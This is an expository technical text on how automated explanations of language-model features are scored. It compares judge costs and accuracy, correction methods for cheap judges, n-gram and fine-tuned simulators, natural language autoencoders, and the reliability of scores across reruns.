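| Test | Input tokens per feature | Of which repeated | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70b | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
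| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The totals work out to about $0.34 per million input tokens for Llama and $3 for Claude. The embedding test is cheaper than any of these, using about 4,000 tokens per feature and costing about $50 for 100,000 features.

The Claude price for all-at-once simulation is hypothetical. Providers of leading closed models do not return the probabilities it needs, so a researcher would have to pay for the token-by-token version. Even with an open model, the usual settings may not return enough probabilities. Chen ran Llama 3.1 8b as an all-at-once simulator and first collected the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In 21 of 100 trial texts, at least one position had no number among those 20, so Chen collected the top 100 instead. The full run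 of 11,590 texts took just over two hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip. The chip was busy less than 5% of the time because most of the work was sorting probabilities on an ordinary processor.

Paying more for simulation did not bring scores closer to human judgment. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fit a total of 700 texts, on a four-point scale. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for the embedding test, the cheapest method.

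The price of scoring a feature depends on how many texts the judge reads. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini would cost $125 per million features, using five texts per feature. At 100 texts per feature, the same judge would have cost about $2,500 per million.

Scoring also costs more than writing the explanations. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features at $200. That looks low, since 40 examples of 32 tokens per feature would cost about $435 at the Llama price above. Running detection on the same features would cost $5,880.

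Simulation also occupies hardware for longer than detection or fuzzing. On one graphics card, Llama 3 70b took about 4 seconds to judge five texts in EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing tests and about 74 seconds in simulation. Part of the difference came from software that forced the simulator to write its predictions in a valid format.

### The same tests at late-2026 prices

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a small model. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Both companies also offer prompt caching, which stores the processed form of repeated instructions so that later queries can reuse them at a lower price, $0.01 per million tokens for Luna and $0.20 for Fable 5.2.

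Combining these prices with the token counts from 2024 gives the following costs for 100,000 features and 100 texts per feature:

| Test | GPT-6 Luna | Luna with caching | Claude Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $182 | $75 | $14,560 | $5,280 |
| Fuzzing | $208 | $81 | $16,680 | $5,600 |
| Simulation, all at once | $1,050 | $262 | $83,940 | $15,690 |
| Simulation, token by token | $7,300 | $3,250 | $584,320 | $232,540 |

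The all-at-once rows again show only the token cost, whether or not the provider returns the probabilities. The cached figures are a best case because they leave out the small charge for storing the instructions and assume the prompt is long enough to cache. Some providers set a minimum length, which the 600 shared tokens of a detection prompt may not reach. Token counts would also vary slightly between models, because each model divides text into tokens differently.

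Caching helps least when the judge generates a lot of output, because output can't be cached. With Fable 5.2, caching cuts the price of all-at-once simulation by 81%, but that of token-by-token simulation by only 60%. Output makes up about 80% of the remaining token-by-token price.

The price gap between a cheap judge and a strong one has grown. In 2024, detection cost about nine times as much with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as with Llama 70b. In late 2026, it costs 80 times as much with Fable 5.2 as with Luna. Running detection without caching on the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 would cost about $29,000 with Luna and $2.3 million with Fable 5.2.

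Batching and reasoning can also change the bill by a factor of two. Researchers who can wait for results often pay less if they send requests in batches, which halves the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example. Reasoning raises the bill because recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens as output. If the judge wrote just 200 tokens of reasoning per query, detection would cost about $380 with Luna and $30,600 with Fable 5.2.

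### How scores change with the judge

Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three judges and found these median scores:

| Judge | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

On fuzzing and detection, the two larger judges gave similar scores, so paying more for Sonnet brought no visible improvement. Simulation is a harder task, and Sonnet did better at it. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of fuzzing or detection with Llama to the price of simulation with Sonnet. By that comparison, simulation is about 50 times as expensive, rather than five or six times.

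With the 8b model as judge, the median scores on the three tests fell to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.26. The medians were the same when Paulo and colleagues instead had the 8b model write the explanations, so a weak judge lowered the scores about as much as a weak explainer did.

A judge that gives lower scores can still put explanations in roughly the right order. EleutherAI found that scores from judges of different sizes were correlated. Paulo and Belrose measured this more precisely by comparing five models with people on their intruder test (finding the one text in five that does not activate the feature), using 56 features:

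| Judge | Correlation with people | Correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 | 1 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| QwQ 32b | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Llama 8b found the intruder only 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and an average of 65% for people. Its scores were nearly useless as a measure of how interpretable the features were, yet they still correlated with the human scores at 0.64. Above that size, bigger models did not always agree better with people. QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, did as well as Llama 70b, and the inexpensive Gemini Flash matched Sonnet. The test did not include explanations, so these figures measure how well the models recognize patterns in text and only indirectly how well they apply a written rule.

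Chen's comparison of simulators shows a larger loss. One simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text. On the same texts for 49 features, Jev's mean simulation score was 0.331 and Llama 3.1 8b's was 0.194. Both scores fell to about 0.02 or less when explanations were swapped between features, so even the weaker simulator's score depended on the explanation. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 in 2023. Most of that lead came from predicting which texts would have higher activations overall, and little from picking out the right tokens within a text.

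A judge's accuracy can depend on the installation as well as the model. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, Chen found that Llama 3.1 70b had a balanced accuracy of 0.812 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.864. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 70b locally on a reconstruction of the same test items, it reached 0.861, a gain about as large as the gap between the two models. Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen could not repeat the check for it and used the open model Gemma 3 27b instead.

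### Judges in use in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o mini was the standard cheap judge in 2025, used by both *SAEBench* and Puri and colleagues. Researchers in 2026 have used a wider range of judges. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses Gemini Flash for all its scoring and notes that it did not study the effect of changing the judge. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an AI agent that investigates features, and uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to write the explanations and to judge them. Two of the researchers also rated the explanations without seeing the automatic scores.

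A model that both writes and judges explanations may interpret a vague phrase the same way in both roles, even if another reader would interpret it differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by having a Qwen model explain and a Mistral model judge, then swapping them. A result that holds in both directions is less likely to be specific to one model.

Many explanations are never scored by a judge. Neuronpedia lets visitors generate new explanations with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its page for one GPT-2 feature lists three explanations, including "the word 'at' when used in the phrase 'all at once'", and none has a score.

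### Sampling error and judge error

A cheap judge can read more texts for the same money, which reduces the effect of chance. If a judge is right about 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n random texts is

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

For a true accuracy of 0.8, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.13 with 10 texts and 0.04 with 100. With only 10 texts, the measured accuracy could easily be 0.6 or 1.0 by chance.

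More texts do not remove the judge's own errors. Suppose a flawless judge using a certain explanation would be right on 90% of texts, but the actual judge gives the opposite answer on a random share e of them. Its expected accuracy is then

measured accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e

If e is 10%, the measured accuracy is 0.82. Testing on a million texts would make that figure very precise, but it would still be 0.08 too low.

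Late-2026 prices make the choice concrete, since judging 10 texts with Fable 5.2 costs as much as judging 800 with Luna. As an illustration, assume that the strong judge reverses 2% of its answers and the cheap one 10%. The total error combines the bias (the gap between the expected and the correct score) with the standard error, as √(bias² + standard error²):

| | Cheap judge, 800 texts | Strong judge, 10 texts |
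|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (correct value 0.90) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Bias | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Standard error for one feature | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Total error for one feature | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Total error for the average of 1,000 features | 0.08 | 0.016 |

The cheap judge with more texts is slightly better for a single feature, but the strong judge is about five times as accurate for an average over 1,000 features. This is because sampling errors mostly cancel across features, while the bias affects every feature in the same direction. A researcher who wants to report the quality of a whole set of explanations should therefore spend money on the judge before more texts.

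The bias matters less if the aim is only to rank explanations. An explanation that deserves 0.80 would get 0.74 from the cheap judge, while one that deserves 0.90 would get 0.82. The order stays the same, and although the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, 800 texts are enough to detect it. A test of that size can also include more weak activations and hard negatives than a test of 10 texts.

This argument assumes that the weaker judge makes errors at the same rate for every explanation. A small model might apply the explanation "the word 'stop'" almost perfectly but struggle with one about sarcasm, and its ranking would then favor simple explanations over accurate ones. Errors can also be correlated. A judge that misunderstands an explanation is likely to misapply it to many texts, so 800 answers may share a single mistake.

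### False positives and rare features

The cheap judge's errors lower measured precision the most. When a feature is rare, the judge's false positives can outnumber its true positives even if the explanation is flawless, which limits how high measured precision can be. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data.

Measurements by Puri and colleagues give an idea of how common false positives are. They had GPT-4o rate texts on their scale from 0 (does not fit the explanation) to 2 (clearly fits), then checked how often cheaper judges gave the same rating. The last two columns of the table use the earlier formula for precision to show the most that each judge could measure for a flawless explanation. They treat GPT-4o as correct, use the agreement on texts rated 2 as recall and, as a worst case, count any other answer on a text rated 0 as a false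 positive:

| Judge | Agreement on texts rated 0 | Agreement on texts rated 2 | Highest precision, half of texts active | Highest precision, 1 in 1,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3b | 77.4% | 70.3% | 76% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 82.0% | 85.6% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70b (compressed) | 88.7% | 92.6% | 89% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 79.3% | 92% | 1.2% |

In a balanced test, a perfect explanation could score reasonably well with all four judges. On natural text, none of them could measure its precision at much above 1%. A judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to measure it at 50%, and every judge in the table has a far higher rate. A larger sample would reduce the random error in the estimate but not the bias from false positives.

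The two best judges in the table, GPT-4o mini and Llama 70b, make different mistakes. GPT-4o mini rejects more of the texts that do not fit an explanation, but it misses a fifth of those that clearly fit, while Llama 70b catches nearly all of them. Switching from Llama 70b to GPT-4o mini could therefore raise measured precision and lower measured recall, with no change in the explanations. All the judges did badly on texts that partly fit, which are often the ones that distinguish a good explanation from a slightly broad one. Even GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on only 45% of these texts.

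Having a strong judge recheck only the texts that a cheap judge accepted can lower the false positive rate. For example, if 1,000 of a million texts activate the feature, a cheap judge with GPT-4o mini's error rates accepts about 793 of them and 65,900 of the inactive texts. If the strong judge then keeps all 793 and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest, the highest measured precision rises from about 1% to 55%. At the prices of Luna and Fable 5.2, this would cost about $115, compared with $1,456 for having the strong judge check all million texts.

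The 55% figure is probably optimistic, because when one judge mislabels a text, another is more likely to mislabel it too. The method costs $115 per feature, so it suits studying a few important features closely, such as those a safety monitor depends on.

### Checking a cheap judge against a strong one

When there are too many features for a strong judge to score them all, it can measure the cheap judge's errors on a subset, and the researcher can use those measurements to correct the rest of the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a correction for language models that grade other models' answers. It uses human labels as the reference, but a strong judge's answers can replace them here.

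Let θ be the share of texts that the strong judge would accept. The cheap judge accepts a share q₁ of the texts that the strong judge accepts, and rejects a share q₀ of those that the strong judge rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the cheap judge's overall share of yes answers, y, is a mixture of correct and mistaken ones:

y = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

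Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (y + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₀ and q₁ are both 0.90, and the cheap judge accepts 74% of activating texts and 12% of inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81. The formula corrects the rate for activating texts to 0.64/0.80, or 80%, and the rate for inactive texts to 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%, which raises the balanced accuracy to 0.89. The researcher should estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for activating and inactive texts, because inactive texts may be easier to judge.

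When few texts fit the explanation, a small error in q₀ changes the corrected false positive rate a lot. If the true q₀ were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 0.92, the rate would be 4.9%. Estimating q₀ with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 900 texts that the strong judge rejects, which is too many to collect for every feature. Pooling texts from many features avoids this, but only if the cheap judge's error rates are similar for all of them.

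*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, as it is with a weak judge. The formula multiplies any error in y by 1.25 if both rates are 0.90, and by five if both are 0.60.

The same study compares this correction with PPI++, a method that adds a correction instead of dividing by one:

estimate = strong judge's average on the subset + λ × (cheap judge's average on the other texts − cheap judge's average on the subset)

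The researcher chooses λ, usually between 0 and 1, to make the estimate as stable as possible. If the cheap judge is uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the strong judge's answers. Suppose the strong judge's average accuracy on the subset is 0.86, while the cheap judge's is 0.80 on the subset and 0.78 on everything else. With λ at 1, the estimate is 0.86 + (0.78 − 0.80), or 0.84.

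Running detection on 100,000 features with Luna costs $182, and rechecking a random 1,000 of them with Fable 5.2 costs another $146. The total is $328, compared with $14,560 for using Fable 5.2 on all of them. If the difference between the two judges' scores varies across features with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 1,000 rechecked features are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.003.

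The corrected average is little help in judging any single feature. EleutherAI suggested estimating a calibration curve for this, which would predict the strong judge's score for a feature from the cheap judge's score. If the two judges' scores have correlation r, the best straight-line prediction leaves a share √(1 − r²) of the standard deviation in the strong judge's scores unexplained. That share is 48% for Llama 70b and Sonnet on the intruder test (r = 0.88) and 76% for Llama 8b and Sonnet (r = 0.65). At 76%, the curve would be of little use for choosing individual explanations.

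The features for the recheck have to come from a random sample. If the strong judge sees only explanations that the weaker judge scored highly, it can catch undeserved high scores but will miss good explanations that the weaker judge rejected.

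## Simulators built from n-gram patterns or by fine-tuning

In 2024, Gao and colleagues stopped using GPT-4 simulation because it made precision too expensive to measure. They replaced it with a program that searches for n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens such as "don't stop". The program can find every match in a large body of text with very little computation, and the researchers then only need to check how many of the matches activate the feature.

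Training a small language model as the simulator also saves money. Unlike n-gram matching, this works with explanations in ordinary English.

### Building patterns from a feature's activations

Gao and colleagues used an improved version of N2G, a method that Foote, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *Neuron to Graph* (2023). An N2G explanation is a set of token patterns instead of a sentence. N2G finds these patterns by changing a text and rerunning the subject model on it.

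Suppose the "don't stop" feature has an activation of 9 on the last word of "Please don't ever stop". N2G looks for the shortest ending of the text that keeps at least half of that activation. It then replaces the earlier tokens in that ending, one at a time, with a meaningless padding token. With invented activations, the tests might go like this:

| Text given to the subject model | Activation on "stop" | What N2G does |
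|---|---|---|
| stop | 0 | Adds another token |
| ever stop | 0 | Adds another token |
| don't ever stop | 8 | Keeps this ending |
| (padding) ever stop | 0 | Keeps "don't" |
| don't (padding) stop | 7 | Turns "ever" into a wildcard |

The resulting pattern is "don't", then any token, then "stop". Gao and colleagues also insert padding at the start of the text, in case the feature depends on a token's position.

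N2G stores the patterns in a tree that begins with the activating token and works backwards. In this example, "stop" is at the top. One branch leads to "don't", another to "can't", and a third to a wildcard and then "don't". The end of each branch records how strongly the feature responded to that pattern.

To predict activations on a new text, the program looks for each token in the top layer of the tree. If it finds the token, it compares the preceding tokens with the branches below. If an entire branch matches, the program predicts the stored activation; otherwise, it predicts zero. For example, in "Please don't stop at this stop", only the first "stop" matches.

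Foote and colleagues' original version of N2G has an extra step for finding patterns that the example texts do not contain. It uses DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, to generate replacements for the important tokens, such as "never" for "don't". It then keeps the replacements that preserve at least half of the activation.

### How well the patterns predict

Foote and colleagues built patterns for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer language model in about 48 hours on a single graphics card, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, built the pattern from ten and tested it on the other ten. They also tested two simpler rules. One predicts activity on any token that activated the neuron in the first ten texts, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

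| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Same token | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Same token and same five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The first simple rule is too broad and the second too narrow. N2G falls between them because it works out how much context each neuron needs. It did worse in later layers, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract concepts that many different words can express.

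The patterns are also easy to search and compare. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical patterns, and a neuron that responds to almost any repeated sequence of tokens. A polysemantic neuron's patterns often form separate groups. One neuron had three groups, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

Gao and colleagues applied N2G to autoencoder features. They built each feature's patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and used another 16 to measure recall. With samples this small, a phrase that accounts for 5% of a feature's activations has a 44% chance of not appearing in the 16 used to build the patterns, and a recall near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12. The results are therefore more reliable as averages over many features than for any single feature.

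Two of their examples show how much the results can vary. One feature is active in texts that mention pranks and puns, such as "Ripe with Wine Puns". Its patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so nearly every match activated the feature, but the patterns missed almost half of its activations. Another feature is active in dates, times and codes, such as "04Jul65" and "06h30". Its patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, probably because the exact digits change between texts.

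TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations at each token, while ReLU autoencoders keep every positive one. When both had the same number of features and a similar number active at once, N2G explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall on TopK features and only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues took this as evidence that TopK autoencoders produce fewer spurious activations. N2G cannot predict weak activations that follow no clear pattern, so these reduce recall.

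Features were generally easiest to predict in autoencoders with many features and few active at a time. This need not contradict the argument that larger autoencoders make overly broad explanations a bigger problem, because a pattern such as "don't stop" can be as specific as the feature itself, while an explainer writing in English may give only "the word 'stop'". Ordinary explanation scores for 400 features from each autoencoder showed hardly any trend.

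N2G's main limitation is that it captures only simple token patterns. It could not describe a feature for sarcasm, and it would need a separate pattern for every word in a feature about animals. A low N2G score may therefore mean only that n-grams cannot express the feature's meaning. Gao and colleagues called for more expressive explanations that still take little compute to simulate. *Semantic Regexes* proposes a more expressive structured language, whose basic units can stand for abstract concepts as well as wording, and whose modifiers narrow or widen them. However, string matching is not enough to decide whether a text contains a concept, so simulating these explanations requires some of the compute that N2G saves.

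### Replacing features with their simulated values

Precision and recall are also weak measures when a feature is active on most tokens, because a single wildcard, which matches every token, scores well on both without distinguishing strong activations from weak ones. Gao and colleagues proposed a test called explanation reconstruction that takes activation strength into account.

The test extends OpenAI's 2023 experiment, which replaced a neuron's real activations with predicted ones. The researchers simulate all of an autoencoder's features at once. They put the simulated values into the autoencoder's sum in place of the real activations, insert the result into the subject model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

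Before doing this, they multiply each feature's simulated values s by a constant c that brings them as close as possible to the true activations a. The best constant minimizes the average of (a − cs)², which gives

c = average of sa / average of s²

This step penalizes both kinds of error. In the earlier example, "the word 'stop'" picks out 100 texts, but only 20 of them activate the feature. Suppose each text counts as a single prediction and the feature's activation is 10 whenever it is active. If s is 1 for every text containing "stop", then c is 2. The simulation therefore predicts 2 for all 100 texts, which is far too low for the 20 that activate the feature and too high for the other 80.

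More generally, if a feature is always equally strong when active and the simulator answers only yes or no, the best scaling removes this share of the squared error that would remain if every prediction were zero:

share removed = precision × recall

This is 0.20 × 1, or 20%, for the broad explanation and 1 × 0.60, or 60%, for the narrow explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'". The final measure is the subject model's prediction error, so a mistake also counts for more if it changes the model's predictions. Missed activations matter most for features that are often active.

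In GPT-2 small, reconstruction from N2G explanations accounted for more of the model's performance than bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) did. Results improved with larger autoencoders and with fewer features active at a time.

The increase in prediction error needs a sensible baseline, because an autoencoder reproduces the model's state imperfectly even with the real activations. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance relative to a baseline that sets the whole internal state to zero, which damages the model severely. By another measure, inserting the autoencoder made GPT-4 perform like a model trained with 10% of its compute. Perfect explanations of every feature would not close that gap, because it comes from the autoencoder.

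Simulating every feature is also far more expensive with a large language model than with n-grams. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic considered the same kind of test and estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. The estimate covers about 410 million predictions at $30 to $60 per million and appears to leave out the cost of processing the explanation and the text each time. At that rate, a thousand texts would cost $12.5 million to $25 million. Bricken and colleagues thought approximations might reduce the cost.

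### Transluce's trained simulator

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce fine-tuned a simulator that needs little compute (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). Their subject model was Llama 3.1 8b Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, so the researchers explained the two directions separately.

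The simulator is a copy of the same 8B model. It receives only an explanation and a text, and outputs a number from 0 to 10 at each position where it would normally predict the next token. Its prompts are much shorter than a prompted simulator's because it needs no worked examples or placeholders between the tokens.

Ideally, the training data would consist of accurate explanations paired with real activations. But accurate explanations are expensive to write by hand, and selecting good ones automatically requires a simulator. Choi and colleagues got around this by training twice:

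1. For about 2,100 neurons, they paired texts and their activations with explanations chosen at random from several candidates, good or bad. This produced a first simulator.
2. For another 2,000 neurons, they used the first simulator to select the best candidate explanation, then trained the final simulator on those.

The final simulator also helped to choose the published explanations. For each direction of each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini wrote 25 explanations, and the simulator scored them on the 20 most strongly activating texts in a new sample and five random ones. The researchers kept the highest-scoring explanation. Among five candidates for one neuron, a vague explanation about technical information scored 0.01, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB', 'CAB'", followed by a few similar fragments, scored 0.86.

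Generating more candidate explanations gave better results, but with diminishing returns. The researchers therefore trained the explainer on the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. Without that training, GPT-4o mini would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the trained version's results with 50. Selecting the explanation with the highest score also inflates that score slightly. On 100 neurons, the winning explanations scored 0.04 lower on average on new texts.

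The project cost about $21,100, or $0.046 per neuron. Writing the explanations cost $15,951 and simulation cost $5,174. Since the simulator scored 50 explanations per neuron, scoring 1,000 explanations cost about $0.23. Per text, that is about one-fortieth of the 2024 price of all-at-once simulation with a prompted Llama 70b.

Choi and colleagues describe the simulator as a proxy for human judgment, but they did not compare its scores with human ratings. They did compare its preferred explanations with those of a human expert, who could see the simulator's scores and revise each explanation to improve them. On 100 neurons, tested on fresh texts, the results were:

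| Simulator | Automated explanations | Human explanations | Neurons where the automated one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8b | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Prompted Llama 70b | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 |

The fine-tuned simulator had an advantage because it had been trained on explanations similar to the automated ones. The prompted simulator had no such training and still gave the automated explanations a higher average score, so familiarity with their style cannot be the only reason they scored higher.

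For many neurons, the simulator gave low scores to both the human and the automated explanations. Choi and colleagues took this as a good sign, though not as proof that its judgments match people's. They warn that fine-tuning could teach a simulator connections between explanations and activations that people would not understand, which would raise the scores of less meaningful explanations. They suggest training the simulator on the activations people would predict from each explanation.

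The trained simulator makes the test cheaper but no more stringent. With 20 top texts and five random ones, the test is still unlikely to catch an overly broad explanation. Transluce's researchers used the explanations to find and change neurons responsible for errors in the model's behavior, and concluded that they needed more precise explanations and a score based on precision.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) later trained a simulator in the same way on explanations of features from Neuronpedia. They used it to test explainers that receive a feature's direction as input instead of example texts. On 1,550 features that the explainers had not seen in training, the best explainer scored 0.456, slightly above the 0.433 for Neuronpedia's explanations.

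As a baseline in the same study, Li and colleagues gave each feature the explanation of the most similar feature in the training set. These borrowed explanations averaged 0.337. Some may have been correct, since large autoencoders contain many near-duplicate features. Even so, the small gap between this average and the scores above suggests that a moderately high score is weak evidence that an explanation fits one feature better than a similar one.

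### Rebuilding the internal state from a description

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also score a description by how well a trained model can make predictions from it, but they describe the subject model's entire internal state at one token rather than when a feature is active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the subject model together. One turns the internal state into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the state from those paragraphs alone. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains that researchers cannot check a description directly because they do not know what the state encodes.

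The score is the share of the variation in the internal state that the reconstruction captures. With x for the original state, x̂ for the rebuilt one and x̄ for the average state, it is

score = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The score is 0 for always guessing the average state and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Training starts with text summaries written by Claude, which bring the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

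Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only a little, so most of the information does not depend on the exact wording.

Even so, many of the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual false claims. The method also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each internal state, and the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27b took 36 hours on 16 high-end AI chips.

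*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the link between reconstruction and truth more severely. The researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another that started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The normal version's reconstruction scored 0.70 and the false-summary version's scored 0.68, even though 99.3% of the latter's claims were still implausible at the end of training. The share of plausible claims in the normal version also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

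A few accurate details may have been enough for the reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when it made up everything else, and an autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each normal summary scored 0.67. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so larger autoencoders may behave differently. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 identified a text's theme correctly 64% of the time but scored only 0.61 on reconstruction.

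## Whether scores repeat when the test is rerun

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when a researcher reruns the test with different but equally reasonable choices, such as another random sample of texts. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the words in an explanation gives the same result every time, but the count does not show whether the explanation is true. A valid score, however, must also be reliable. If an explanation scores 0.7 on one sample of texts and −0.3 on another, at least one of those scores is misleading.

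### The intraclass correlation

A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is the amount by which one feature's score changes from run to run. The ICC is 1 if rerunning the test never changes a score, and 0 if all the variation is noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the standard estimate from k runs:

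ICC ≈ (B − W) / [B + (k − 1)W]

W is the variance of a feature's scores across the runs, averaged over all features. B is k times the variance of the features' average scores. The table shows three invented features and two possible results of a second run:

| | First run | Second run, stable | Second run, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Feature B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
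| Feature C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ICC with first run | | 0.96 | −0.91 |

The average is 0.50 every time, so it does not show that the unstable run has reversed the ranking. The estimated share of variance can be negative because it subtracts W, even though the true share cannot. With hundreds of features, an estimate slightly below zero usually means that the test found no stable differences between them.

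### Changing one part of the test at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (how consistently a feature's strongest activations fit the explanation). They used autoencoders for two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. Gemini Flash was always the judge. They changed four things, one at a time:

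- **Text collection:** the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the autoencoders), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Random draw:** five draws of ten texts from the 100 that most strongly activated the feature, with a new explanation for each draw.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus. The researchers generally treat values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.50 as poor.

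| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely depended on wording, which suggests that the judge was responding to the meaning of an explanation. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and judged them, which might have made its scores more consistent. But when GPT-4o mini paraphrased the Pythia explanations instead, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

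The random draw should matter as little as the wording, yet no score was reliable across draws. Feature 13746 in Pythia shows how far apart the results could be:

| Draw | Explanation (shortened) | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sections of academic papers | −0.316 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Formal or technical documents | 0.401 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Technical questions or discussions | 0.707 | 0.60 |
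| 4 | Formal or technical documents | 0.451 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Technical discussions or academic content | −0.155 | 0.65 |

All five explanations are about formal or technical writing. But a researcher who ran only the third draw would consider the feature well explained, while one who ran only the first would consider the explanation worse than useless.

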